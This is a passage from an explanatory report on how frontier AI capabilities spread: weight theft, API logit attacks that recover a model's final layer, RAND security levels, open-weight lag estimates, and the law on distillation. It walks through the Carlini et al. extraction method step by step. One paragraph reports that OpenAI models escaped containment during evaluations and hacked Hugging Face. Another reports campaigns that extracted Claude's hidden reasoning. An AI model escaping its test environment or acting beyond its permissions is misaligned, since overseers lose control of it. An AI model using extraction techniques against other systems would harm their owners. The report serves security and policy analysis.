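A recipient needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method. But a good method can improve every model the recipient trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights belong to one model, which newer ones will overtake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore suggest that some insights are more valuable strategically than any single model.

Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead of a rival's would need about a third as much computing power to match the rival's performance.

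DeepSeek's chip shortage shows the limits of this. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, chief executive Liang Wenfeng told investors, in remarks that leaked, that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. That is a shortfall of 12.5 times. At the historical rate, methods would have to be nearly two and a half years ahead to close it:

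8 months × log₂(12.5) ≈ 29 months

A single theft is unlikely to provide such a lead, because much of the past progress came from published research that DeepSeek could already use. The calculation also assumes that every method works equally well with fewer chips, which may not be true. Liang may have had reasons to stress the shortage to investors, and the newsletter *Transformer* uses his remarks to argue for stricter export controls. But even if DeepSeek needed only half as many chips, it would still have been short by a factor of six.

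Chips matter much less for methods that improve an existing model. DeepSeek, for example, turned its V3 model into R1 with only a small fraction of the computing it had used to pre-train V3. Someone who stole a comparable post-training method could apply it to a downloaded open-weight model and skip pre-training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out these methods as a possible danger because a small team could use them to make public models more capable. As open-weight models improve, these secrets become useful to more people.

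### Parameters recovered through an API

An outsider can learn some of a model's weights without breaking in. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed how in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Their attack uses the model's last step, which turns its internal calculations into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The earlier layers reduce the text so far to a list of d numbers, called h. The model then multiplies h by a grid of weights, W, which has one row of d numbers for each token:

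z = W h

Here z is the list of logits. A vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, while d is often only a few thousand. Most of the logits therefore depend on the others, and an outsider can detect this dependence.

Suppose a model has three tokens and d is 2. The outsider sends three prompts and gets these logits.

| Prompt | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
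| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The logit for C is always the sum of the logits for A and B. However many prompts the outsider sends, the results contain only two independent columns, so d must be 2. The row of W for token C must also be the sum of the rows for A and B.

For a real model, the attacker sends more than d prompts and collects the logits in a large table. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, then shows how many independent patterns the table contains, which gives d. The same calculation recovers W, with one ambiguity. If G is any invertible d-by-d grid of numbers, then

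W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

so W and WG can produce exactly the same logits. The attacker learns how the rows of W relate to one another but not the exact numbers in the developer's file.

OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised the logits of different tokens until each appeared among the most likely ones, then subtracted the known increase. By repeating this, they reconstructed the full list of logits.

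In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. This revealed each model's hidden dimension, the number of values it uses internally to represent each token, which was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost under $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension was about 4,096.

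After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the adjustments with the returned probabilities in the way the attack required. This closed the cheapest route but slightly inconvenienced some legitimate customers who had used both features together.

The final layer holds only a small share of a large model's weights. In the biggest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a hidden dimension (d) of 12,288, it had about 618 million weights, or 0.35% of the total. The earlier layers include steps that are not simple multiplication, so this method cannot recover them in the same way. The attack reveals a design detail that developers often keep secret, but it does not produce a usable model. Training another model on the answers from an API captures much more of the capability,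 and ITmedia reports that Google detected one such campaign with more than 100 million prompts.

### Five levels of security

The standard framework for judging a developer's defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. They list 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. These include running unauthorised code on the developer's computers, using stolen passwords, bribing or pressuring staff, breaking into buildings, and tampering with equipment or software before it reaches the developer.

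Real attacks often combine categories. Infosecurity Magazine describes a criminal group that put malicious code into widely used open-source software, collected passwords and access keys for AI tools from the computers that installed it, and sold them to other criminals. A developer that protects its weights very well can still be vulnerable through a small piece of third-party software.

Nevo and colleagues (2024) define five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable type of attacker than the one before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) use the same five types of attacker in their framework for protecting methods. The table lists the attackers' approximate resources from the first study and the second study's measures for protecting methods.

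| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures for protecting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good industry practice |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Rules for classifying data, insider-threat programmes, separate networks, checks on suppliers |
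| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million | Isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 professionals, several years, $1 billion | Stricter forms of the measures at level 4 |

A developer can choose different levels for different secrets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Weights are easier to protect at a high level than methods, because the developer can keep weights on a few machines and restrict access to those machines, while researchers need to discuss methods to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what their work requires, but this can slow research by stopping useful ideas from spreading within the company.

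The 20 experts in the 2026 study considered attacks through people highly feasible for every type of attacker, including amateurs. The study's scores combine the experts' yes-or-no judgements, so the ranking is only rough. Still, the finding fits the public cases. Ding was an employee with legitimate access, and a customer's employee leaked Miqu.

There is little public evidence about which of RAND's security levels the leading developers have reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most of them "might already be implementing" the measures for levels 1 and 2. They think an ordinary company could achieve level 3, but that levels 4 and 5 might require government help. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels when it recommends stronger security for more dangerous capabilities, but these recommendations don't show what security the company has in place.

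Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it said the stricter protections it was introducing should defend against most criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded the most capable state attackers and sophisticated insiders from this claim. The claimed protection is close to RAND's level 3, except that level 3 also covers insiders. Anthropic based the claim on its own assessment, and no leading developer appears to have published an independent audit against RAND's levels.

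Transformer reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face. The reported attack did not involve stealing OpenAI's weights. But OpenAI had failed to stop unauthorised traffic from leaving a test environment, and protecting weights from theft depends on the same kind of control.

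## How long does a frontier capability stay exclusive?

Whichever route a capability takes, it needs time to spread. Researchers usually measure that time as a lag, the gap between two dates:

lag = date an open-weight model reaches a score − date a closed model first reached it

Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about eight. They vary partly because models and skills differ, and partly because the researchers chose different scores and dates.

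### Lag at release and lag today

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index keeps one scale over time, so old and new models can be compared. For each major open-weight model, Raschka looks back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

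Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier (the lag at release). On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the open-weight frontier was 93 days behind the closed one. This lag today grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

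The lag at release measures how long a score of 337 stayed exclusive, not how long the current frontier will. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and the lag for that score could not yet be known because no open-weight model had reached it.

The measured lag also depends on the end date. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind, which is the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to the release of K3's weights on 27 July. But customers could already use K3 through Moonshot's service on 16 July, 84 days after GPT-5.5. The release of the weights is the right end date for anybody worried about unmonitored copies, while the earlier date is right for comparing the two companies.

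A follower can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable, if the leader has just made a large jump. In a similar calculation, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 was already out by then and scored 60.

### Turning points into months

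Some estimates start from a gap in scores and turn it into time by dividing by the frontier's pace:

lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points the closed frontier gains per month

If a source gives the open-weight lag in both months and index points, the two figures can be checked against each other. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. At a steady pace, those figures would agree only if the frontier gained 2 points a month. Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart. At that pace, the frontier would take a little over eight months to gain 8 points.

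Epoch's scores for individual models point to something in between. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already beaten that score on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. Kimi K2.5, released in January, scored 148.2 and was nearly six months behind GPT-5. A four-month lag therefore looks low for the models released early in the year.

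The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's confidence range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, which on its own would allow a lag of anywhere from zero to about eight months. Much of the uncertainty probably affects all models in the same way, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual scores, but a one-month difference between two lag estimates still means very little.

Epoch AI's previous edition, from October 2025, put the average gap at three months and about 7 points. Those figures are consistent with each other, since Epoch compared the gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. But the scores have changed since then, and in the May edition those two models are less than 3 points apart. The rise from 7 points to 8 is therefore not evidence that the gap grew.

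Task lengths need a different formula, because they grow by multiplication. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026. It found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones could, and that the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months:

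lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

These figures agree, but the estimated lag depends on the doubling time. If closed models doubled every four months, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but that seems a lot to conclude from what Mozilla calls a simplified calculation. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla's chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

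### The estimates compared

In its own tests, the government body CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On hacking alone, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

Hacking has more estimates than any other single skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index built for hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by the company Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an estimate for a different skill, based on a test of visual reasoning about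 furniture assembly.

| Source | Measure | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed half the time | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | Tests in four fields, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
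| CAISI | Tests in five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking task | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |

It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for hacking through most of 2025, so its own series shows the lag narrowing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data, also described the lag narrowing over two years, to between four and eight months. But Epoch's general average rose from three months to four, and Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and the two Kimi models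 were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026.

The lag appears to have widened when Barry's estimate is compared with UK AISI's, but the difference may partly reflect the choice of date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare today's best open-weight model with closed models from six to seven months ago. If Epoch counted back from October, the lag when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 was shorter by the number of weeks between the release and October.

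### Why the estimates differ

The biggest known source of disagreement is the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would make it two months behind. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, and two of them were not public, so developers had little chance to train on those two.

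V4 Pro's results fit that explanation. It scored 97% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 92% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2's results show a similar split. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A developer can produce this pattern without cheating, by concentrating on the kinds of task in well-known benchmarks.

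To combine its tests, CAISI uses a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

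CAISI's figures are still quite noisy. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within about 2 percentage points of each other on every test reported for both, except one set of hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 was 7 points ahead. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December. It also dropped abstract reasoning puzzles, one of V4 Pro's weak spots, from the later assessment. The fall from eight months to six could come from the imprecise matching or the dropped puzzles as easily as from real progress. CAISI also compares American models with Chinese ones, which differs slightly from comparing closed models with open ones. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December, according to Raschka, and so about three months behind the Chinese leader.

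Other choices can make the lag look too long. UK AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models a little, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Running downloaded weights with the wrong settings would also lower their scores. CAISI guarded against this by first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

Nearly all the estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available to outsiders. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. He counts only publicly available models, so Claude Mythos Preview does not set a start date in his data. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, the capability stays exclusive for three months longer than the measured lag, minus any time the follower held back its own model.

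Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones, at least in hacking. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, which requires planning over many steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long task. Results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of about 3 hours with 2 million tokens, and of more than 10 hours with 10 million.

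Even the same two models can look close or far apart, depending on the index. On the index Raschka uses, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Fable 5.2 scored 368. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that they scored 47 and 65 on Artificial Analysis's main index, which the company had just revised. One of the tests added in the revision measures how often a model invents answers. The article also projects that the gap could grow to nine months, based on tighter chip supply and better defences against distillation.

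For general ability, the estimates of six to eight months are probably more reliable than those of two to four, because they rely less on tests that developers can prepare for. But the longer estimates are for models from the first half of 2026, and CAISI's general tests have not yet covered K3.1 Pro.

### Why an average says little about one dangerous skill

Suppose an index averages four skills, and the best closed model scores 60 on each of them in January. In May an open-weight model scores 80, 70, 60 and 30. Its average is also 60, so the measured lag is four months, but no open-weight model yet matches the closed model on the fourth skill. If the fourth skill is the dangerous one, four months underestimates how long it stays exclusive. If the first skill is the dangerous one, four months may be too long, because an open-weight model could have reached 60 on it well before May.

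Kimi K3 is a real example of the false alarm. It was 95 days behind on the general index. But in the exploit tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it never got as far as running its own code on the target, which the best closed models did in about half the tasks. K3's lag on that outcome therefore couldn't be measured in July, and no one could have worked it out from the general trend. UK AISI warns that its estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from open-weight models that matched closed ones of late 2025 and early 2026, and doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

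By contrast, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall by CAISI's matches, but only about four months behind in hacking. Developers choose what to train for, so a follower that concentrates on one skill can close the gap in that skill first.

The lag for a dangerous capability also depends on what counts as having it. By July, K3 had succeeded at the simulated network attack at least once, but no open-weight model had succeeded in more than half of its attempts.

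An open-weight model's capabilities matter more in practice than how far it lags behind closed models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. That is a problem for Firefox users even if closed models could do the same six months earlier. None of the estimates in the table measures how much models help with biological weapons, where a lag would matter at least as much.

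### Falling costs

The lag ends with the first open-weight model to reach a score. How many others can then build something similar depends on cost, which falls as developers find methods that need less computing power and as chips improve. If the cost of training a model to some fixed level is C₀ today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years the cost is

C = C₀ / gᵗ

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) describes two effects of falling costs. More organisations can afford to reach a fixed level of capability (the access effect), and everyone, including the leader, gets more capability from the same budget (the performance effect).

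Recent estimates of g are about 3. The eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year, though it is based on data that end in 2023. Mozilla finds that the lowest price for using a model of GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by a factor of 3.0 a year. Competition also affects the price of running models, so the two estimates may agree partly by luck. The table below adds a slower and a faster rate as assumptions.

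Suppose a capability costs $500 million to train today and five organisations can afford it. Nobody knows exactly how research budgets are distributed, so the table uses two guesses. In the first, ten times as many organisations can spend a tenth as much, and in the second, only about three times as many can.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after three years | Organisations able to pay, first guess | Second guess |
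|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $63 million | 40 | 14 |
| 3 times | $19 million | 135 | 26 |
| 5 times | $4 million | 625 | 56 |

In three years, a capability that five organisations could afford might be affordable to 14 or to more than 600, depending heavily on the efficiency rate and the number of mid-sized budgets. The table assumes that each organisation has the skill and the chips to use its money.

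The performance effect keeps the leaders ahead. If training efficiency triples each year, a leader that still spends $500 million three years from now can train a model that would cost $13.5 billion with today's methods. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level, or 3.3 years at the slower rate and 1.4 years at the faster one.

Using a capability also gets cheaper. UK AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use the developers' list prices, which can rise. Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its output price by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026, the first such increase for an open-weight model.

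People who want to run a model on their own hardware have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### What the lag cannot tell us

Efficiency gains of this size are too slow to explain the lags in the first table without some help. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. At the eight-month halving time, an elevenfold saving should take more than two years:

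8 months × log₂(11.4) ≈ 28 months

K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 in less than six months. That lag is calculated from one score and two release dates, so it doesn't show why the gap closed so quickly. Moonshot may have caught up partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic accuses it of doing. It may also have used published research, found better methods of its own, or trained towards the benchmarks in the index. OpenAI may have used much less computing power than Epoch thinks, or used it for abilities the index doesn't cover.

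## Why do contracts, property rights and restricted-access programmes fail to bind copiers?

Besides using technical defences, a developer can try to keep a capability exclusive for longer by setting contract conditions, claiming that copiers have taken its property, or giving only vetted users access to its most capable models. But contracts bind only the people who accept them, property law covers little of what a distiller takes, and vetting controls only one way of getting the capability.

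Breaking a developer's terms is also different from breaking the law. The Reuters report in Khaleej Times states that distillation is not illegal. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, told the New York Times that its legality is unclear and that courts have not explicitly decided the question, according to her law firm Beck Reed Riden's page *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Both can be right, because the technique is lawful in itself but some ways of getting the model's answers may not be. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) likewise argues that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and what limits applied to that access.

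### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bar individual users from using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which apply to businesses, bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers also may not resell access without Anthropic's approval, or support anyone else who tries to do any of this.

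How far the ban extends is less clear. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train a tool that summarises documents or sorts content, but not a general-purpose chatbot. But it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is the obvious way to train a summarising tool. This could honestly confuse a small business, but not a company building a rival to Claude.

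Both companies' terms allow them to close the account of a customer that breaches them, which is the quickest remedy. Getting money is harder. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses generally limits a customer's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer that bought the 800,000 responses in the earlier cost example would have paid about $178,000. The limit does not apply to wilful misconduct, which should be easy to show against a company that used thousands of fake accounts, but harder against one that claims it misunderstood the rule.

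American companies don't always follow these terms either. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. OpenAI does not appear to have sued xAI over this, although xAI is identifiable and within reach of American courts.

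When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, it had not announced a lawsuit against them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. Instead, it had cut off the access it knew about and was urging Washington to tighten export controls.

### Who the contract binds

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it, a rule called privity. Suppose a reseller opens accounts with a provider and sells access to a programmer. The programmer collects 50,000 answers and publishes them as a free dataset, which a start-up then uses to train a competing model.

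| Party | Did it accept the provider's terms? | What can the provider do? |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Yes, when it opened the accounts | Close the accounts and sue for breach, if it can find out who owns them |
| Programmer | Probably not, having dealt only with the reseller | Little, unless the programmer knowingly helped the reseller break the terms |
| Start-up | No | Ask websites to remove the dataset, but not sue the start-up for breach of contract |

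The start-up did what the provider's terms forbid, but the provider has no contract with it. Anthropic's clause against helping third parties doesn't solve this, because it binds the customer who gives the help, not the third party who receives it. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, concludes that a provider would struggle to sue a distiller that bought outputs from a reseller unless it could prove that the two had acted together. Variant openly favours distillation as a counterweight to the largest AI companies, but *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, by the legal scholar Guan, also lists the need for a direct contractual relationship (privity) among the obstacles to a contract claim.

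Open-weight release puts even more distance between the provider and the final user. If a Chinese developer distils Claude and publishes the student's weights, an American company can distil the student without using Anthropic's services. Anthropic would have only a weak contract claim against that company, even though both are in the same country. Variant expects such indirect distillation to become a major dispute and cites Inkling, a model that the American company Thinking Machines trained with the help of open Chinese models, as an example.

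A provider that has a contract with the distiller still needs evidence to enforce it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that the provider may have to prove who acted, which account they used, what they intended and what measurable harm they caused. Proxy resellers make each of these harder to prove, since a single account can carry requests from many customers. OpenAI described networks of unauthorised resellers in its February 2026 letter to Congress, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

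### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the United States, a provider's contract claim might fail even when the breach is clear. Contract claims fall under state law, and federal copyright law can override, or "preempt", a state claim that is really about copying. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, so the provider could be left with neither a contract claim nor a copyright claim.

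Variant thinks that bans on training are vulnerable to this argument because they restrict what people do with copied text and every customer has to accept them. Rules about access, such as those against false identities and shared passwords, are safer because they concern the customer's conduct. But the provider has to show harm from the access itself. When the social network X sued the data company Bright Data for collecting its posts, the court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data. It still dismissed the contract claim because the only harm X described came from collecting and selling the data.

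When Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic argued for preemption, claiming that federal copyright law governed Reddit's claims. In March 2026 a federal court disagreed and sent the case back to a state court. That ruling should help Anthropic if it tries to enforce its own terms, but a defendant could cite Anthropic's earlier argument against it.

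A distiller might also argue that the ban on training competing models breaks antitrust law, because it makes customers promise not to compete. The distiller would have to show that the ban harms competition, which may be difficult when several companies sell similar models.

### Who owns the answers

Copyright would solve the privity problem, because a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work, with or without a contract. But American copyright protects works that people create, and the model writes the answers. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office considered how much a person must contribute to an AI output for copyright to protect it, as Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* explains. A provider contributes little to any particular answer, so most answers to a distiller's questions probably have no copyright.

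Providers also give users whatever rights they might have in the outputs. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users receive all of the company's rights in outputs, "if any", as long as they follow the terms. A user who broke the terms might not receive those rights, but that would help Anthropic only if it had any.

A provider could instead claim that the answers derive from its weights or training data, but Variant considers both claims weak. The training process sets the weights, so they may have no human author, and other people wrote most of the training data. A distiller could also argue that training on the answers is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a court rejected that defence for a start-up that had copied legal summaries to train a competing research tool. Anthropic could cite that case,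 but it has itself relied on fair use to defend its training on books.

American law also forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works. The rule applies to a distiller that evades a provider's blocks only if those blocks protect a copyrighted work.

Sokhansanj argues against changing the law to give AI companies rights over their models' outputs. Such rights would let companies control later uses of text they did not write, including uses unrelated to competing models. Patents do little to stop distillation, since it does not by itself use a patented method.

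### Are the answers trade secrets?

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who gets it by improper means, such as theft or deception, but not someone who works it out from a product they acquired fairly. Weights and training methods can be trade secrets, as Google's data-centre technology was in the Ding case. But a distiller takes neither the weights nor the documents describing the methods, and any customer can see the model's ordinary answers, so these are not secret.

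A provider's best argument is that millions of answers together reveal something that a few do not. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a trade secret claim against a defendant accused of collecting a huge number of online life insurance quotes. Variant thinks a similar argument might work against a distiller that used fraudulent accounts, though no court has accepted that answers can stand in for the secrets behind them. Sokhansanj thinks *Compulife* does not extend that far, because it involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

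Hidden reasoning traces fit the definition of a trade secret much better than finished answers do, because providers deliberately keep the traces from ordinary customers. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the legal position would be different if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. In September, Anthropic described campaigns that had got Claude to write out its hidden reasoning. If that account is accurate, trade secret law may be more useful than Sokhansanj expected, at least against the distillers who got the traces.

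### When distillation might count as hacking

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not break this law just because they use their authorised access for an improper purpose. A customer who distils a model through a legitimate account has therefore probably broken the provider's terms but not the CFAA.

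Once a provider has revoked a company's access, however, returning through false accounts may count as unauthorised access. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's details to extract protected records from a public website. Variant agrees that providers have a good argument against banned users who return, but notes that a civil claim also requires a loss of at least $5,000. Some courts count the cost of investigating the intrusion and improving security towards this, while others require harm to the computer systems, which a distiller that pays for its requests may not cause.

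This makes a ban useful even if the distiller evades it, because the ban helps show that any later access was unauthorised. The provider still has to prove that the returning user is the one it banned.

The table applies the American rules to five situations.

| Conduct | Against the provider's terms? | Illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling a competing model through an honest account | Yes | Probably not a crime, and a contract claim might fail |
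| Returning through false accounts after a ban | Yes | Possibly, under the CFAA |
| Paying with stolen cards or using stolen API keys | Yes | Yes, whatever the purpose |
| Buying saved conversations from a reseller | The reseller breaks them, but the buyer may never have accepted any | Unsettled |
| Distilling a published model that was itself distilled from a closed one | No, if the company never used the closed model | Probably not |

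Most of the legal risk therefore comes from how a company gets the answers. The companies that Anthropic accuses of using fraudulent accounts are in a much worse legal position than a company that trains on a dataset it found online.

### Enforcing a judgment abroad

Judgments are hardest to enforce against the defendants in the strongest cases. Variant calls a claim against a Chinese AI company "a right without a remedy", because an American company could win in court but would rarely be able to enforce the judgment. A defendant with no property in the United States could ignore it.

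Arbitration might help a little. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards, so an award could in principle be easier to enforce in China than an American court judgment. But OpenAI would first have to show that the Chinese company had agreed to arbitration, which is difficult if the account was in someone else's name.

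American authorities can also act without the developer, by prosecuting people within their reach or imposing sanctions. A developer cannot count on either, because the government decides whether to act.

### Licences on open weights

Some open-weight licences restrict how people can use a model and its output. Meta's licence for Llama 2 did not let people use the model's output to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this, but anyone who distributes a model made with Llama or its output must give it a name that starts with "Llama". DeepSeek named one of the models it distilled from R1 "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B", which includes "Llama" but does not start with it. Meta does not appear to have taken any public action over the name.

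Anyone who copies ordinary software outside its licence's conditions infringes copyright, even if they never agreed to the licence. This may not be true of model weights. If the weights have no human author, as Variant argues, the licence is only a contract, and someone who gets the file from a friend or a torrent has not agreed to it.

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta used copyright to have GitHub remove a tool for downloading the weights. The dispute did not lead to a ruling on whether copyright protects weights.

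A developer also has little chance of noticing when someone breaks a rule against harmful use, because it happens on that person's own computer. A rule about the model's name is easy to check. Many leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5.3, have permissive licences anyway, so a copier has almost no conditions to break.

### Access for vetted users only

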